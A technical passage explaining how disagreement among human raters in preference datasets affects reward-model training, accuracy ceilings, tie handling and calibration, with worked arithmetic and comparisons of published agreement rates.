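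The researchers also checked whether the experts departed from the score on the same pairs. Two people who each depart from it independently on 21 percent of pairs should disagree on about 33 percent. When ten experts judged the same 200 pairs, 44 of the 45 pairings of experts disagreed less often than independent errors would imply. They caution that this count isn't enough by itself, because some comparisons are harder than others, and people who find the same pairs hard will make mistakes on the same pairs. Their argument relies on how far disagreement falls below the expected rate after they allow for difficulty.

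Someone who had trusted the score would have discarded a good deal of real expertise as noise. Still, the 5 percent estimate covers only constant errors. Okabe and colleagues mention close calls between similar diagrams as a source of mistakes, and the sigmoid would mostly absorb those as ordinary disagreement. The full share of mistaken votes could therefore be higher.

### Raters with different error rates

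A single flip rate for everyone is also unrealistic. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) notes that participants in crowdsourced evaluations can vary widely in quality, and builds rater quality into the Bradley-Terry model. The idea goes back at least to 2013, when Crowd-BT gave each worker a reliability score between 0 and 1, as *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) describes.

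Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, set out two ways to write such a model. For rater *k* and a reward gap Δ in favour of A, the chance of a vote for A is either

c_k · σ(Δ) + (1 − c_k) · σ(−Δ), or σ(α_k · Δ)

In the formula on the left, c_k is the chance that the rater reports the label correctly, so 1 − c_k is the rater's flip rate. In the formula on the right, α_k is a rater-specific version of the ability parameter β. A careless rater with c_k = 0.8 and an undiscerning rater with α_k = 0.35 both choose A about 80 percent of the time when the gap is 4. When the gap is 8, the careless rater still chooses A about 80 percent of the time, while the undiscerning rater chooses it 94 percent of the time.

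The true gaps are unknown, so these methods have to estimate them together with the annotators' reliability. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates the "true" preference for each comparison from the votes, calculates how often each annotator's label matches it, and uses those rates to estimate the preferences again. It repeats these steps until the estimates converge, then gives each annotator a reliability score. The method drops comparisons that it estimates to be ties, since the training that follows requires a winner.

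This kind of score measures agreement with a fitted consensus. *E³mo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on understanding emotion, states that its reliability figure is a model estimate and not an independent measure of the annotator's accuracy. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates the reliability of 227 annotators in the preference dataset MultiPref while it trains a language model. It lowers the weight of annotators whose labels consistently conflict with the preferences the model is learning. The paper calls these annotators noisy, but the method would also lower the weight of someone whose tastes are unusual but consistent.

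This matters most when raters fall into two camps with fixed opinions, which *Judging with Confidence* (2025) treats as a division of the population, not as error. Suppose 70 raters like detailed answers, 30 like short ones, and all vote accordingly on thousands of pairs. A reliability model will assign the 30 lower reliability because they keep voting against the consensus. Their votes then carry less weight, so the fitted preference for detailed answers rises above 0.7.

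Hosseini and colleagues' method can also give a rater negative trust, which reverses each of their votes. This works well for the raters it is meant for, those who systematically report the opposite of the truth, because their votes are as informative as honest ones once reversed. Applied to the two camps, it could turn 30 people's votes for short answers into votes for long ones. The paper also shows that the data alone cannot identify which raters are adversarial, because reversing every reward and every trust value gives an equally good fit. The method therefore assumes that reliable raters outnumber adversarial ones, and in synthetic tests where that was true it found the right orientation about 99 percent of the time. In a robot-control task with a known goal, a rater's reliability can be defined independently of the vote count, but for goldfish poems a "reliable" rater may only be one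 who agrees with the majority.

### Questions with known answers

An employer can compare raters with an expert who judges a sample of the same pairs, rather than with one another. Liu and colleagues calculate that this is expensive when the pairs are close. If the preference for A over B is 70/30, a fully attentive rater picks A 70 percent of the time, and one who guesses on a fifth of pairs picks A 66 percent of the time. In three of the four datasets they examined, telling attentive raters from less attentive ones takes between 100 and 500 checked labels per rater, even if the checker knows the true preference probability of every pair. They add that a company able to pay experts for that much checking could pay them to label the data instead, but would then need a way to check the experts.

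Raters who guess are easier to detect on obvious pairs. If every careful person would choose A, an attentive rater picks it 100 percent of the time, and one who guesses on a fifth of pairs picks it 90 percent of the time. Survey designers call such items golden questions and hide them among the ordinary ones. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) derives two requirements: the answer has to be nearly certain, and the question has to look like the rest so that raters don't save their attention for it.

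They use a trained reward model to find candidate golden questions, taking the pairs whose predicted preference is furthest from 50/50. Among the tenth of pairs with the most extreme predictions, the model's choice matched the human label more than 90 percent of the time on most of the six datasets. They then ran an experiment with 90 annotators recruited through Prolific. Some hidden items were golden questions, and others were traditional checks containing an instruction such as "Please select the first option". Annotators who got every golden question right were more accurate on the remaining pairs than those who missed at least one. The traditional checks separated good annotators from bad ones less well, probably because they are easy to spot.

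These answers are "known" only in the sense that the reward model predicts them with high confidence, which reflects people's agreement about similar pairs in the training data. A misconception that nearly everyone shares could therefore be listed as a correct answer. The paper suggests having human experts filter the candidates, which would help with misconceptions about the seasons but not with questions of taste.

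If raters miss 5 percent of the golden questions and make errors at the same rate on every pair, correcting for those errors changes the 70/30 split to 72/28, so 28 percent of careful raters would still choose B. If raters make more mistakes on close calls, errors might account for much more of the split. Golden questions are chosen for being easy, so they can't show whether errors account for more of the split on close calls.

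Liu and colleagues propose another check in *How Humans Help LLMs*, which is to show the same rater some pairs twice. It needs no answer key, and a rater with minority tastes can pass it. In their model the rater repeats the earlier choice with probability

½ + η(1 − δ) / 2

where η is again the chance that the rater is paying attention, and δ allows for attentive people who change their minds. They expect δ to be small. If it is zero, a rater who pays attention 90 percent of the time repeats 95 percent of their choices. But Thurstone's observer has no settled answer to repeat. Someone with a 70 percent chance of choosing A on each occasion makes the same choice twice 58 percent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). With δ at zero, the formula would rate that person as attentive on 16 percent of pairs, even if they had read every word both times.

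## What a 70 percent agreement rate implies for expected accuracy

Two raters drawn at random from a pool that splits 70/30 agree 58 percent of the time, as often as Thurstone's observer repeats a 70 percent choice. A paper could report either the 70 or the 58 as the "agreement" on this pair. It could also compare each rater with a reference label, such as an expert's choice or a majority vote, and get a third number:

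- 70 percent of labels favour A.
- Two raters agree 58 percent of the time.
- One rater agrees with the majority of five other raters 63.5 percent of the time.

Mistaking an agreement rate for a preference probability also understates the reward gap. Suppose a paper reports that two raters agree on 70 percent of pairs, and every pair has the same probability p that a rater prefers the more popular response. Then p² + (1 − p)² = 0.7, which gives p = 0.816. Each pair therefore splits about 82/18, with a reward gap of 1.49. Reading the 70 percent as p would imply a 70/30 split and a gap of 0.847.

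### The best score a model can get

Developers usually test a reward model on labels kept out of training, and count the model as right when it gives the recorded winner the higher score. If 70 percent of raters prefer response A to response B, the model does best by scoring A higher, which matches 70 percent of the labels on average. A larger model or more training data can't improve on this, because the model's input doesn't identify the rater who judges the pair.

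Real datasets mix close pairs with lopsided ones. Let *m* be the margin, |2p − 1|, which is 0 for an even split, 0.4 for a 70/30 split and 1 for a unanimous vote. The favoured response gets a share (1 + m)/2 of the votes. Two raters agree if both choose it or both reject it, and the squares of the two shares add up to (1 + m²)/2. Averaging over all pairs, with E for the average, gives

agreement between two raters = (1 + E[m²]) / 2

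best possible accuracy on single labels = (1 + E[m]) / 2

The agreement rate determines the average squared margin, E[m²], while the ceiling on accuracy depends on the average margin, E[m]. Squaring a number between 0 and 1 never makes it larger, so E[m] is at least E[m²]. The variance of *m* can't be negative, so E[m] is at most the square root of E[m²]. With 70 percent agreement, E[m²] is 0.4, so E[m] is between 0.4 and 0.632 and the ceiling is between 70 and 81.6 percent.

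At 70 percent agreement, the accuracy ceiling is lowest when raters are unanimous on 40 percent of pairs and split evenly on the rest. The best model then gets all of the first group right and half of the second, for an accuracy of 70 percent. The ceiling is highest, at 81.6 percent, when every pair splits 81.6/18.4. If the margins (the difference between the two responses' shares) are spread evenly between 0 and 1, agreement is 66.7 percent and the ceiling is 75 percent.

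| Agreement between two raters | Lowest possible ceiling | Highest possible ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 72.4% |
| 65% | 65% | 77.4% |
| 70% | 70% | 81.6% |
| 75% | 75% | 85.4% |
| 80% | 80% | 88.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 94.7% |

The rate at which humans agree with one another is a lower bound on the highest accuracy a model can reach, because a person who tries to match another person's label adds their own variability, while a model that always picks the favoured response doesn't. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI paper on summaries of Reddit posts, labelers agreed with one another on 68.6 percent of comparisons between summaries from one model. A reward model with 6.7 billion parameters agreed with them on 70.8 percent. *HREF* (2024), a benchmark with four annotators per pair, gives 67.0 percent for humans and 67.4 percent for its best automatic judge.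 Both gaps are small, and even a larger one wouldn't show that the model judges text better than people do.

*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) splits the annotators of each item into two groups, estimates the performance ceiling from one group and scores the classifier on the other, because using the same labels for both would fit the ceiling to their noise. If a classifier still beats the ceiling by more than sampling error, the paper's rule is to suspect an underestimated ceiling, leaked test labels or mismatched procedures rather than claim superhuman performance.

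The ceiling also assumes that the model's only input is the text. In the earlier example of two camps, one preferring detailed answers and the other short ones, giving the model each rater's camp as well would raise the highest accuracy it can reach from 70 to 100 percent.

### Accuracy if the dissenting labels are mistakes

On the error reading, labels that disagree with the right answer make a good model look worse than it is. Suppose that the flip rate ε is constant and that raters make their mistakes independently. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so 70 percent agreement implies a flip rate of 18.4 percent. The earlier correction for flipped labels also works for a model's score, with the score *s* on the noisy labels in place of *q* and the true accuracy *a* in place of *p*:

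a = (s − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

For a model that matches 75 percent of the labels,

a = (0.75 − 0.1838) / (1 − 0.3676) ≈ 0.895

If disagreement is labelling error, the model picks the right response on about 89.5 percent of pairs, and most of its apparent failures are bad test labels. The same calculation works under the probability reading, with 81.6/18.4 splits in preference replacing the errors. The model then favours the more popular response on about 89.5 percent of pairs and matches a person's choice 75 percent of the time, where the highest achievable rate is 81.6 percent.

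The correction depends heavily on the noise rate ε, and estimates of ε vary widely. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates the noise rate at 3.58 percent in HelpSteer, 38.97 percent in HH-RLHF and 47.77 percent in SHP, three public datasets with human labels. A score of 75 percent corresponds to a true accuracy of 76.9 percent at the HelpSteer rate, but to an impossible 163 percent at the HH-RLHF rate.

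Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes the comparisons that HH-RLHF comes from. A preference model (Anthropic's term for a reward model) reached 74, 70 and 67 percent accuracy on three test sets from that project. If 39 percent of the labels were random reversals, no model could expect to score above 61 percent. Either the 39 percent estimate is too high for these test sets or many of the suspect labels follow patterns that a model can learn. Labels that follow such patterns may still be mistaken, but the formula doesn't apply to them because they aren't random noise.

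The formula also fails for a dataset that mixes unanimous pairs with pairs on which annotators split evenly. On the evenly split pairs, the flip rate would be one half and the formula would divide by zero. If those pairs have a right answer, the votes contain no information about it.

### Testing against a majority

Testing the model on majority labels reduces the effect of stray votes. If *p* is 0.7 on a pair, five raters favour A by 5–0 with probability 0.168, by 4–1 with probability 0.360 and by 3–2 with probability 0.309. These add up to 0.837, so a model that always prefers A scores 83.7 percent on majority labels, while the same model scores 70 percent on single labels.

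How much a majority helps depends on how the disagreement is spread over pairs:

| Raters behind each test label | Ceiling if p = 0.7 on every pair | Ceiling if p = 0.816 on every pair | Ceiling if 40% are unanimous and 60% evenly split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 81.6% | 70% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 91.1% | 70% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 95.4% | 70% |

In both of the last two columns, two raters agree 70 percent of the time. Majority votes can therefore help distinguish datasets that have the same pairwise agreement rate.

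*Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that labelers agreed with one another 68.6 percent of the time. They matched the majority of at least three others 74.4 percent of the time, with a standard error of two points. Given the same pairwise agreement, a labeler would match the majority of three others 74.4 percent of the time if every pair had the same margin, about 72 percent if margins were spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1, and 68.6 percent if every pair were either unanimous or evenly split. The exact match with the first figure is luck, since some groups were larger than three, and the second figure is also close to the observed rate. Still, the result counts against a dataset made up only of unanimous and evenly split pairs.

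In the same project, taking the most common of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 percent. The researchers still usually collected one label per comparison so they could cover more comparisons. The majority label is an easy correction if disagreement is labelling error. If disagreement instead reflects preference probability, the majority label shows only which response most people prefer and discards the size of the minority.

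Removing split votes raises the maximum expected accuracy further. *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, built a "golden set" from comparisons on which all three annotators agreed. If *p* were 0.7 everywhere, three raters would be unanimous on 37 percent of pairs, and a model that always preferred the favoured response would match 92.7 percent of those unanimous labels. AI judges matched *RMB*'s golden set between 76 and 98 percent of the time, depending on the method and the kind of judgment. We can infer little from those scores about how the judges would do on pairs that people disagreed about.

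Counting a rater's own vote in the majority can also inflate the agreement rate. If *p* is 0.7, a rater matches the majority of five other people 63.5 percent of the time, but matches the majority of a group of five that includes them 74.6 percent of the time. If all five voted by coin toss, each would still match the group's majority about 69 percent of the time.

In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) asked panels of five professional designers to compare AI-generated graphics on criteria such as typography and colour harmony. They report that a single designer matched the panel's majority 74.1 percent of the time, which they call the single-rater ceiling. A small model trained on the data scored 61.1 percent, and nine off-the-shelf systems scored below 55 percent. A model could exceed the single-rater ceiling by always picking the design most designers favour, so the trained model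 may have more than 13 points of room to improve.

### What ties do to the numbers

Most preference datasets force a choice or discard ties, which makes it hard to tell how often annotators who disagree have opposite preferences and how often they are indifferent. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) had two groups, trained in-house annotators and people hired from the general public, judge 209 pairs of responses. Both groups could answer that the first response was better, worse or the same.

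The groups agreed on 70 percent of the pairs and gave opposite verdicts on 4.5 percent. On the remaining 25.5 percent, one group picked a winner and the other called it a tie. Yan and colleagues also report that verdicts on the samples judged good or bad were 77 percent consistent and 6.5 percent opposite. These figures don't add up to 100, so this subset must still include some pairs that only one group called a tie. When both groups named a winner, they named the same one about 92 percent of the time (77 out of 83.5).

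Now suppose that the form had no "same" button and that everyone who pressed it had instead picked a winner at random. The percentages imply that the groups chose the same winner on about 53 percent of pairs and that at least one group called a tie on about 42 percent. Half of that 42 percent would match by chance, so the groups would agree on about 74 percent of pairs and contradict each other on about 26 percent. That is more than five times as many contradictions as before, although nobody's opinion would have changed. The extra contradictions would be mistakes under the error reading, while under the probability reading a model would learn them as preferences, even though the people who picked at random had none.

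Researchers who do record ties have several ways to score them. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a study of instruction-tuned models, gives a full point when two annotators agree, half a point when only one of them calls a tie, and nothing otherwise. Its annotators reached 72 percent. To see how much the rule matters, take raters who choose A 49 percent of the time, "same" 30 percent and B 21 percent:

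| Scoring rule | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Only identical answers count | 37% |
| Half a point for a one-sided tie | 58% |
| Drop every pair with a tie | 58% |
| No tie button, and undecided raters guess | 54% |

The OpenAI summary researchers left out comparisons in which either person was indifferent. Anthropic was slightly stricter and kept only comparisons in which the crowdworker's preference was stronger than the weakest option on the scale. Both choices remove close calls, which tends to raise measured agreement and the score a model can reach on the remaining labels.

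*HelpSteer3-Preference* reports a reliability of 0.890, which isn't comparable to a 70 percent agreement rate. It is a weighted Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance and penalises large differences on the rating scale much more than small ones. The team computed it after the filtering described earlier and after dropping samples whose three remaining annotations were still more than two points apart. The paper gives this filtering as one reason for the high figure. We can't derive a ceiling from it on the accuracy of predicting a new rater's choice.

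### Published agreement rates

*Safe RLHF* (2023) had crowdworkers judge helpfulness and safety separately, and compared their agreement with that of crowdworkers who gave one overall preference. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) compared human labels with the choices of three language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

| Source | What the figure compares | Figure |
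|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Two labelers, on the training data | 72% |
| | A labeler and a researcher | 77 ± 2% |
| | Two researchers | 73 ± 4% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Two labelers who produced training data | 72.6 ± 1.5% |
| | Two labelers who produced none | 77.3 ± 1.3% |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Researchers and crowdworkers | about 63% |
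| *How Far Can Camels Go?* | Two annotators, with half points for one-sided ties | 72% |
| *Safe RLHF* | Crowdworkers, on overall preference | 61.65% |
| | Crowdworkers, on helpfulness | 69.00% |
| | Crowdworkers, on safety | 66.53% |
| Yan and colleagues | Two groups, with ties as a possible answer | 70% |
| *RMB* | Annotators, on helpfulness | 70% |
| | Annotators, on harmlessness | 86% |
| *HREF* | Each annotator and the others (leave-one-out) | 67.0% |
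| *HelpSteer3-Preference* | The three most similar annotations (weighted kappa) | 0.890 |
| Zhu and colleagues | One designer and the majority of five | 74.1% |
| Wedgwood and colleagues | Language models and human labels | about 70% |

Many of these figures are close to 70 percent, but they don't all measure agreement between the same kinds of people. Researchers sometimes compare them as if they did. Ouyang and colleagues compared agreement among their InstructGPT labelers with the 73 percent agreement between researchers in the summary project, though that project also had a figure for pairs of labelers. Anthropic's paper calls its 63 percent poor compared with those two projects, but its figure is for agreement between researchers and crowdworkers, while the InstructGPT figures are for agreement among labelers.

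The agreement rate can depend as much on which pairs are compared as on who labels them. In the summary project, agreement ranged from about 65 percent for the least proficient labelers on the hardest comparisons to about 85 percent for the most proficient on the easiest. The researchers agreed about 65 percent of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80 percent on the easiest. They reached about 95 percent when they had discussed the comparisons, but the ceiling formulas assume independent judgments, so they don't cover that case.

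Agreement also depends on what annotators are asked. The crowdworkers in *Safe RLHF* agreed more on helpfulness and on safety than on which response was better overall. People may agree that one response is more helpful and the other safer, but weigh the two differently. *RMB*'s annotators agreed much more often about harmlessness than about helpfulness. A single accuracy ceiling for a dataset that mixes these two judgments would be too low for harmlessness and too high for helpfulness.

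### A third of the labels reversed without any raters

The simulation in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* shows how low the ceiling on accuracy can be even with no misreading and no differences in taste. The researchers sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a single small language model, grouped them into 300,000 pairs, and scored them with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of a human judge. They then drew one label per pair with the Bradley-Terry formula, and 33.6 percent of the labels went against the higher-scoring response.

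The 70-billion-parameter model whose scores were used to generate these labels would match only 66.4 percent of them, and no other model given only the text could be expected to do better. Two independent draws of the labels would agree even less often, between 55.4 and 66.4 percent of the time. Many people would attribute such figures to carelessness if the labels came from human raters.

We know exactly how these labels were produced, but we can't tell from that whether a third of them are errors or all of them are valid samples from a preference probability.

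The 33.6 percent depends on the scale of the scoring model, so it isn't an estimate of how often people disagree. Doubling all the model's scores would keep the same winners but double every gap, so fewer labels would go against the scores. The figure also depends on which pairs are compared. Responses sampled from the same model tend to be similar, and the OpenAI researchers found their lowest agreement on pairs of summaries from a single model.

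### How close reward models come to the ceiling

The fairest comparisons use accuracy and agreement figures for the same project and the same kind of pair. The early OpenAI papers provide a few:

| Pairs | Reward model's accuracy | Agreement between labelers | Possible ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries by a 1.3-billion-parameter model | 70.8% | 68.6% | 68.6–80.5% |
| Summaries by a 6.7-billion-parameter model | 69.7% | 70.8% | 70.8–82.2% |
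| Summaries by a model trained with RLHF | 62.3% | 60.4% | 60.4–72.8% |
| InstructGPT responses | 72.4% | 72.6% | 72.6–83.6% |

The first three rows come from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* and the last from Ouyang and colleagues. All four reward models are near the bottom of the possible range, so they may have been almost as good as possible or had about ten points left to gain. Sampling error adds to this uncertainty, especially in the third row, where the agreement rate has a standard error of nearly six points. The InstructGPT reward models scored 69.6 percent on labelers whose judgments were not in their training data.

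Accuracy can also fall because the highest achievable accuracy falls. Anthropic's preference model scored 74, 70 and 67 percent on three test sets with progressively better responses. The researchers took the decline as a sign that good responses are harder to tell apart. If people also split more evenly on such pairs, even a perfect model's accuracy would decline.

Much stronger models don't clearly exceed these numbers on everyday human preferences. The judges that Wedgwood and colleagues tested (GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) matched human labels on roughly 70 percent of 27,734 pairs, after the researchers removed prompts with objectively correct answers. We would expect this if the ceiling were low. But the judges weren't trained on those raters, so part of the remaining 30 percent could be a difference in taste that a trained reward model would learn.

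GPT-5.1 agreed with the human labels only about 30 percent of the time on Reddit questions about academia and law. Random errors can pull agreement down towards 50 percent but not to 30, so such low agreement suggests a systematic difference in what Reddit users and GPT-5.1 prefer, or labels reversed during data processing. Wedgwood and colleagues find, for example, that Reddit users favoured legal advice to take matters into one's own hands, while GPT-5.1 was more cautious.

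Reward models score much higher on benchmarks. *HelpSteer3-Preference* reported in 2025 that the top models exceeded 95 percent on RewardBench. The paper's own models scored 82.4 percent on RM-Bench and 73.7 percent on JudgeBench. A score of 95 percent would be impossible on single human labels with 70 percent agreement, where the ceiling is at most 81.6 percent, but RewardBench doesn't consist of such labels. GPT-4 chose the winners for some of RewardBench's chat prompts. In its maths problems, the preferred and rejected answers use different formatting, so a model may be able to pick winners without checking the maths.

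Training on noisy labels also looks less harmful when the test labels are clean. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced half of the training labels with random ones, and its reward model's average score on RewardBench fell from 84.3 to 75.7 percent. If half of the test labels had also been replaced with random ones, the same model would have scored about 63 percent.

None of these accuracy figures shows whether a model has learned the preference probability of 0.7. Accuracy depends only on which response the model scores higher, so a model that puts A ahead by 0.847 and one that puts it ahead by 3 both match 70 percent of the labels on a 70/30 pair.

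## Reward-model training and calibration under each reading

Unlike accuracy, the training loss does distinguish a gap of 0.847 from a gap of 3. Reward models train on the log loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded winner. If the model gives A a 70 percent chance and the label says A, the loss is −ln 0.7, or 0.357. If the label says B, it is −ln 0.3, or 1.204. When 70 percent of labels favour A, a model that gives A the probability *t* has an expected loss of

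L(t) = −0.7 · ln t − 0.3 · ln(1 − t)

| Probability given to A | Reward gap | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 0.6 | 0.405 | 0.632 |
| 0.7 | 0.847 | 0.611 |
| 0.8 | 1.386 | 0.639 |
| 0.9 | 2.197 | 0.765 |
| 0.95 | 2.944 | 0.935 |
| 0.99 | 4.595 | 1.389 |

With seventy labels for A and thirty for B, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability that A is preferred is 0.7, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.847. Each label for A pushes the gap up with a gradient of size 1 − σ(gap), and each label for B pushes it down with a gradient of size σ(gap). At a gap of 0.847, the A labels push up by 0.3 each and the B labels push down by 0.7 each, so both totals are 21 and they cancel. At a gap of 3, the total downward push is about nine times the upward push.

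Without information about the rater's identity, no reward model can have a loss below 0.611 nats on this pair, which is the entropy of a 70/30 split (a nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms). A model that always predicts 50/50 has a loss of 0.693, so predicting the exact preference probability lowers the loss by only 12 percent. A developer who saw a test loss of 0.61 on a dataset of 70/30 pairs might conclude that the model had learned almost nothing, when it had learned everything it could from the text.

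On the error reading, the floor measures the error in the labels. With corrected labels, the loss could fall to zero, and the right probability for A would be close to 1. But if the test labels come from the same raters, a model that gives A a probability of 0.99 has more than twice the expected loss of one that gives 0.7. Someone who holds the error reading but picks models by their loss on raw labels will therefore pick the 0.7 model, which they should consider underconfident.

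### What training recovers from a whole dataset

Pukdee and colleagues prove a general version of this result. The expected Bradley-Terry loss over a dataset equals a term that doesn't depend on the model plus a weighted average of how far the model's probabilities are from the observed ones. Pairs that the dataset compares more often get more weight. The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which for our pair is the expected loss minus 0.611, so it is 0 at a stated probability of 0.7 and 0.324 at 0.95.

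Training can bring the distance to zero on every compared pair if the preference probabilities obey the product rule, so that some set of scores reproduces them all, and if the model is flexible enough to express those scores. Otherwise, training finds the closest set of probabilities that obeys the rule. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 70 percent of the time, and the dataset compares the three pairs equally often. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives 64, 64 and 76 percent. More labels would not help, because no three scores can produce 70 percent on all three pairs.

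Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley-Terry rule holds if, for each prompt, the winning and losing responses are drawn independently from two sources, such as a strong language model and a weak one. A response's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the strong source to its probability under the weak one. The researchers warn that the rule may fail when someone creates the winning response by editing the losing one, because the two texts are then closely related.

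They also simulated comparisons among 16 items to test the case where the rule fails. With about 131,000 comparisons, the model's estimates differed from the true preference probabilities by an average of 2.8 percentage points when it was trained on data that followed the rule, and 6.6 points when the data broke it, even though its scores were equally close to the best available ones in both cases. The simulation shows how the mechanism works, but the size of the error depends on how strongly the researchers broke the rule, so little can be inferred from it about human data.

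### Correcting the model's probability for flipped labels

The theorem concerns the labels as raters recorded them, mistakes included. If a well-fitted model gives A a 0.7 probability of being chosen, that is the right forecast of the next label under both readings, because the next rater is as likely to disagree or make a mistake as the earlier ones were. A test on held-out labels from the same raters therefore can't show which reading is right.

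On the probability reading, the developer can use the 0.7 as it stands. On the error reading, it still needs the correction for flips, p = (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε), with the model's probability in place of *q*:

| Model's probability for A | Corrected, ε = 0.1 | Corrected, ε = 0.2 | Corrected, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.625 | 0.667 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.833 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.875 | 1.0 | impossible |
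| 0.9 | 1.0 | impossible | impossible |

The correction never changes which response comes out ahead, so it has no effect on accuracy, but it magnifies the model's errors. If the model gives 0.66 when the true share of labels is 0.7, the corrected figure at ε = 0.3 is 0.9 instead of 1.0. The impossible entries can also rule out a flip rate. If a model gives 0.9 on many pairs, and the labels on those pairs agree about 90 percent of the time, the flip rate can't be a constant 20 percent.

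Applying the formula after training is slightly inaccurate because a constant flip rate breaks the product rule. Suppose careful raters would prefer A to B and B to C by 75/25, and therefore A to C by 90/10. A flip rate of 10 percent turns these into 70/30, 70/30 and 82/18, but two 70/30 steps imply 84.5 percent for A over C. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives about 69 percent on the two short steps and 83 percent on the long one. The discrepancy is small here but grows with the flip rate. Developers can avoid it by including the flip rate in the training formula, much as Christiano and colleagues did with their 10 percent of random answers. The scores then describe the clean preferences, and the formula adds the errors.

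This arithmetic does not apply if raters make most of their mistakes on close calls. Under the sigmoid model of errors, the corrected probability for A is 1 whatever the size of the gap, so the developer needs to know only the gap's sign.

### Learning a frequency from single labels

Most pairs have only one label, so the model has to learn the theorem's proportions from similar pairs. Suppose a dataset contains a thousand prompts, each with one plain answer and one that adds an example. Raters prefer the answer with the example 70 percent of the time, and the model can't tell the pairs apart in any other way that matters. It then has to give all of them about the same probability, and the log loss is lowest if that probability is 0.7. *Judging with Confidence* proves a similar result for language models trained as judges. If a judge gets a higher reward for a smaller squared error between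 its stated probability and a single yes-or-no label, its best policy is to report the true preference probability on almost every pair.

The model may treat the wrong pairs as similar. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) lists this dependence on similar samples among the weaknesses of Bradley-Terry reward models, because a label doesn't record which quality of a response decided the choice. Suppose half of the thousand pairs split 90/10 because the example clears up a confusing point, and the other half split 50/50 because it adds nothing. A model that can't tell the two kinds apart will give 0.7 to all of them. Its probabilities will match the overall frequency exactly but be wrong by 20 percentage points on every pair.

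Pukdee and colleagues use "connectivity" to mean how well a dataset's comparisons determine score differences on the pairs that matter later. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them on general instructions from one of them, UltraFeedback, with labels from a strong reward model. Training on UltraFeedback itself gave 82.2 percent accuracy. SHP (Reddit posts and replies) gave 78.4 percent, and HH-RLHF, which had much lower connectivity to the test pairs, gave 74.0 percent.

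SHP's result is hard to reconcile with the estimate, given earlier, that 47.77 percent of its labels are noise. If that many labels were randomly reversed, 10,000 SHP labels would contain no more information about preferences than about 20 clean ones, which is too few to train a useful reward model.

### When a network memorises its labels

A large network can distinguish every pair in its training data, so it doesn't have to pool labels across similar pairs. It can memorise each label and keep lowering its training loss indefinitely by widening the reward gaps. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) points out that treating the recorded winner as certain sets a target probability of 1, which only an infinite reward gap can reach.

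*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0, so the first should beat either of the others 73 percent of the time. The dataset compares the first with the second a thousand times and the first with the third only once. The thousand labels give a good estimate of the 73 percent probability. The single label drives the estimated reward gap between the first and third responses to infinity, and there is a 27 percent chance that it favours the third, which then appears infinitely better than the first.

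Suppose a network trains on many 70/30 pairs with one label each, and memorises them so well that it gives each recorded winner a probability of 0.99. Its training loss is 0.01. On fresh labels for the same pairs, its average loss is 1.94, nearly three times that of a model that always answers 50/50. Its accuracy is 58 percent, the rate at which two raters agree, while the best possible is 70 percent. A developer who tracked only accuracy would notice this moderate shortfall but miss the severe miscalibration.

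This is a failure under both readings. On the probability reading, 0.99 is wrong on every pair. On the error reading, it is about right on the 70 percent of pairs that were labelled correctly and badly wrong on the rest, where the network gives 0.99 to the worse response.

Something like this happens in practice. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao cite the InstructGPT team's observation that a reward model's test loss can start to rise after a single pass through the data. Pukdee and colleagues use the average reward gap to measure how well a model separates responses, and they report gaps between 8.8 and 11.3 in the experiment with four public datasets. On the Bradley-Terry scale, even a gap of 8.8 means a preference probability above 99.9 percent, but the models picked the right response on 74 to 82 percent of test pairs.

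The usual precaution is to stop training after one pass over the data, before the network memorises much. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao propose a method that also updates the labels. On each pass, the model trains on the labels, and then the labels move towards the model's predicted probabilities, so hard labels gradually become soft. Pairs with many comparisons still converge to their true frequencies. A pair with only one comparison has little influence, because its label softens before the model fits it closely.

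### How researchers measure calibration

A reward model is calibrated if, when it gives a response a 0.7 probability of being preferred, the labels favor that response in about 70 percent of pairs. Researchers usually test this by sorting predictions into bins, such as 0.6 to 0.7, and comparing the average prediction in each bin with the share of labels that agreed. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average absolute difference across bins, weighted by the number of predictions in each. If a model predicts 0.9 for 400 pairs and 280 labels agree, and predicts 0.6 for 600 pairs and 360 labels agree, the differences are 0.2 and 0, and the ECE is 0.08.

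This test needs only one label per pair. If annotators would split 70/30 on each of a thousand pairs, the share of labels favoring the majority's choice will usually fall within three points of 70 percent.

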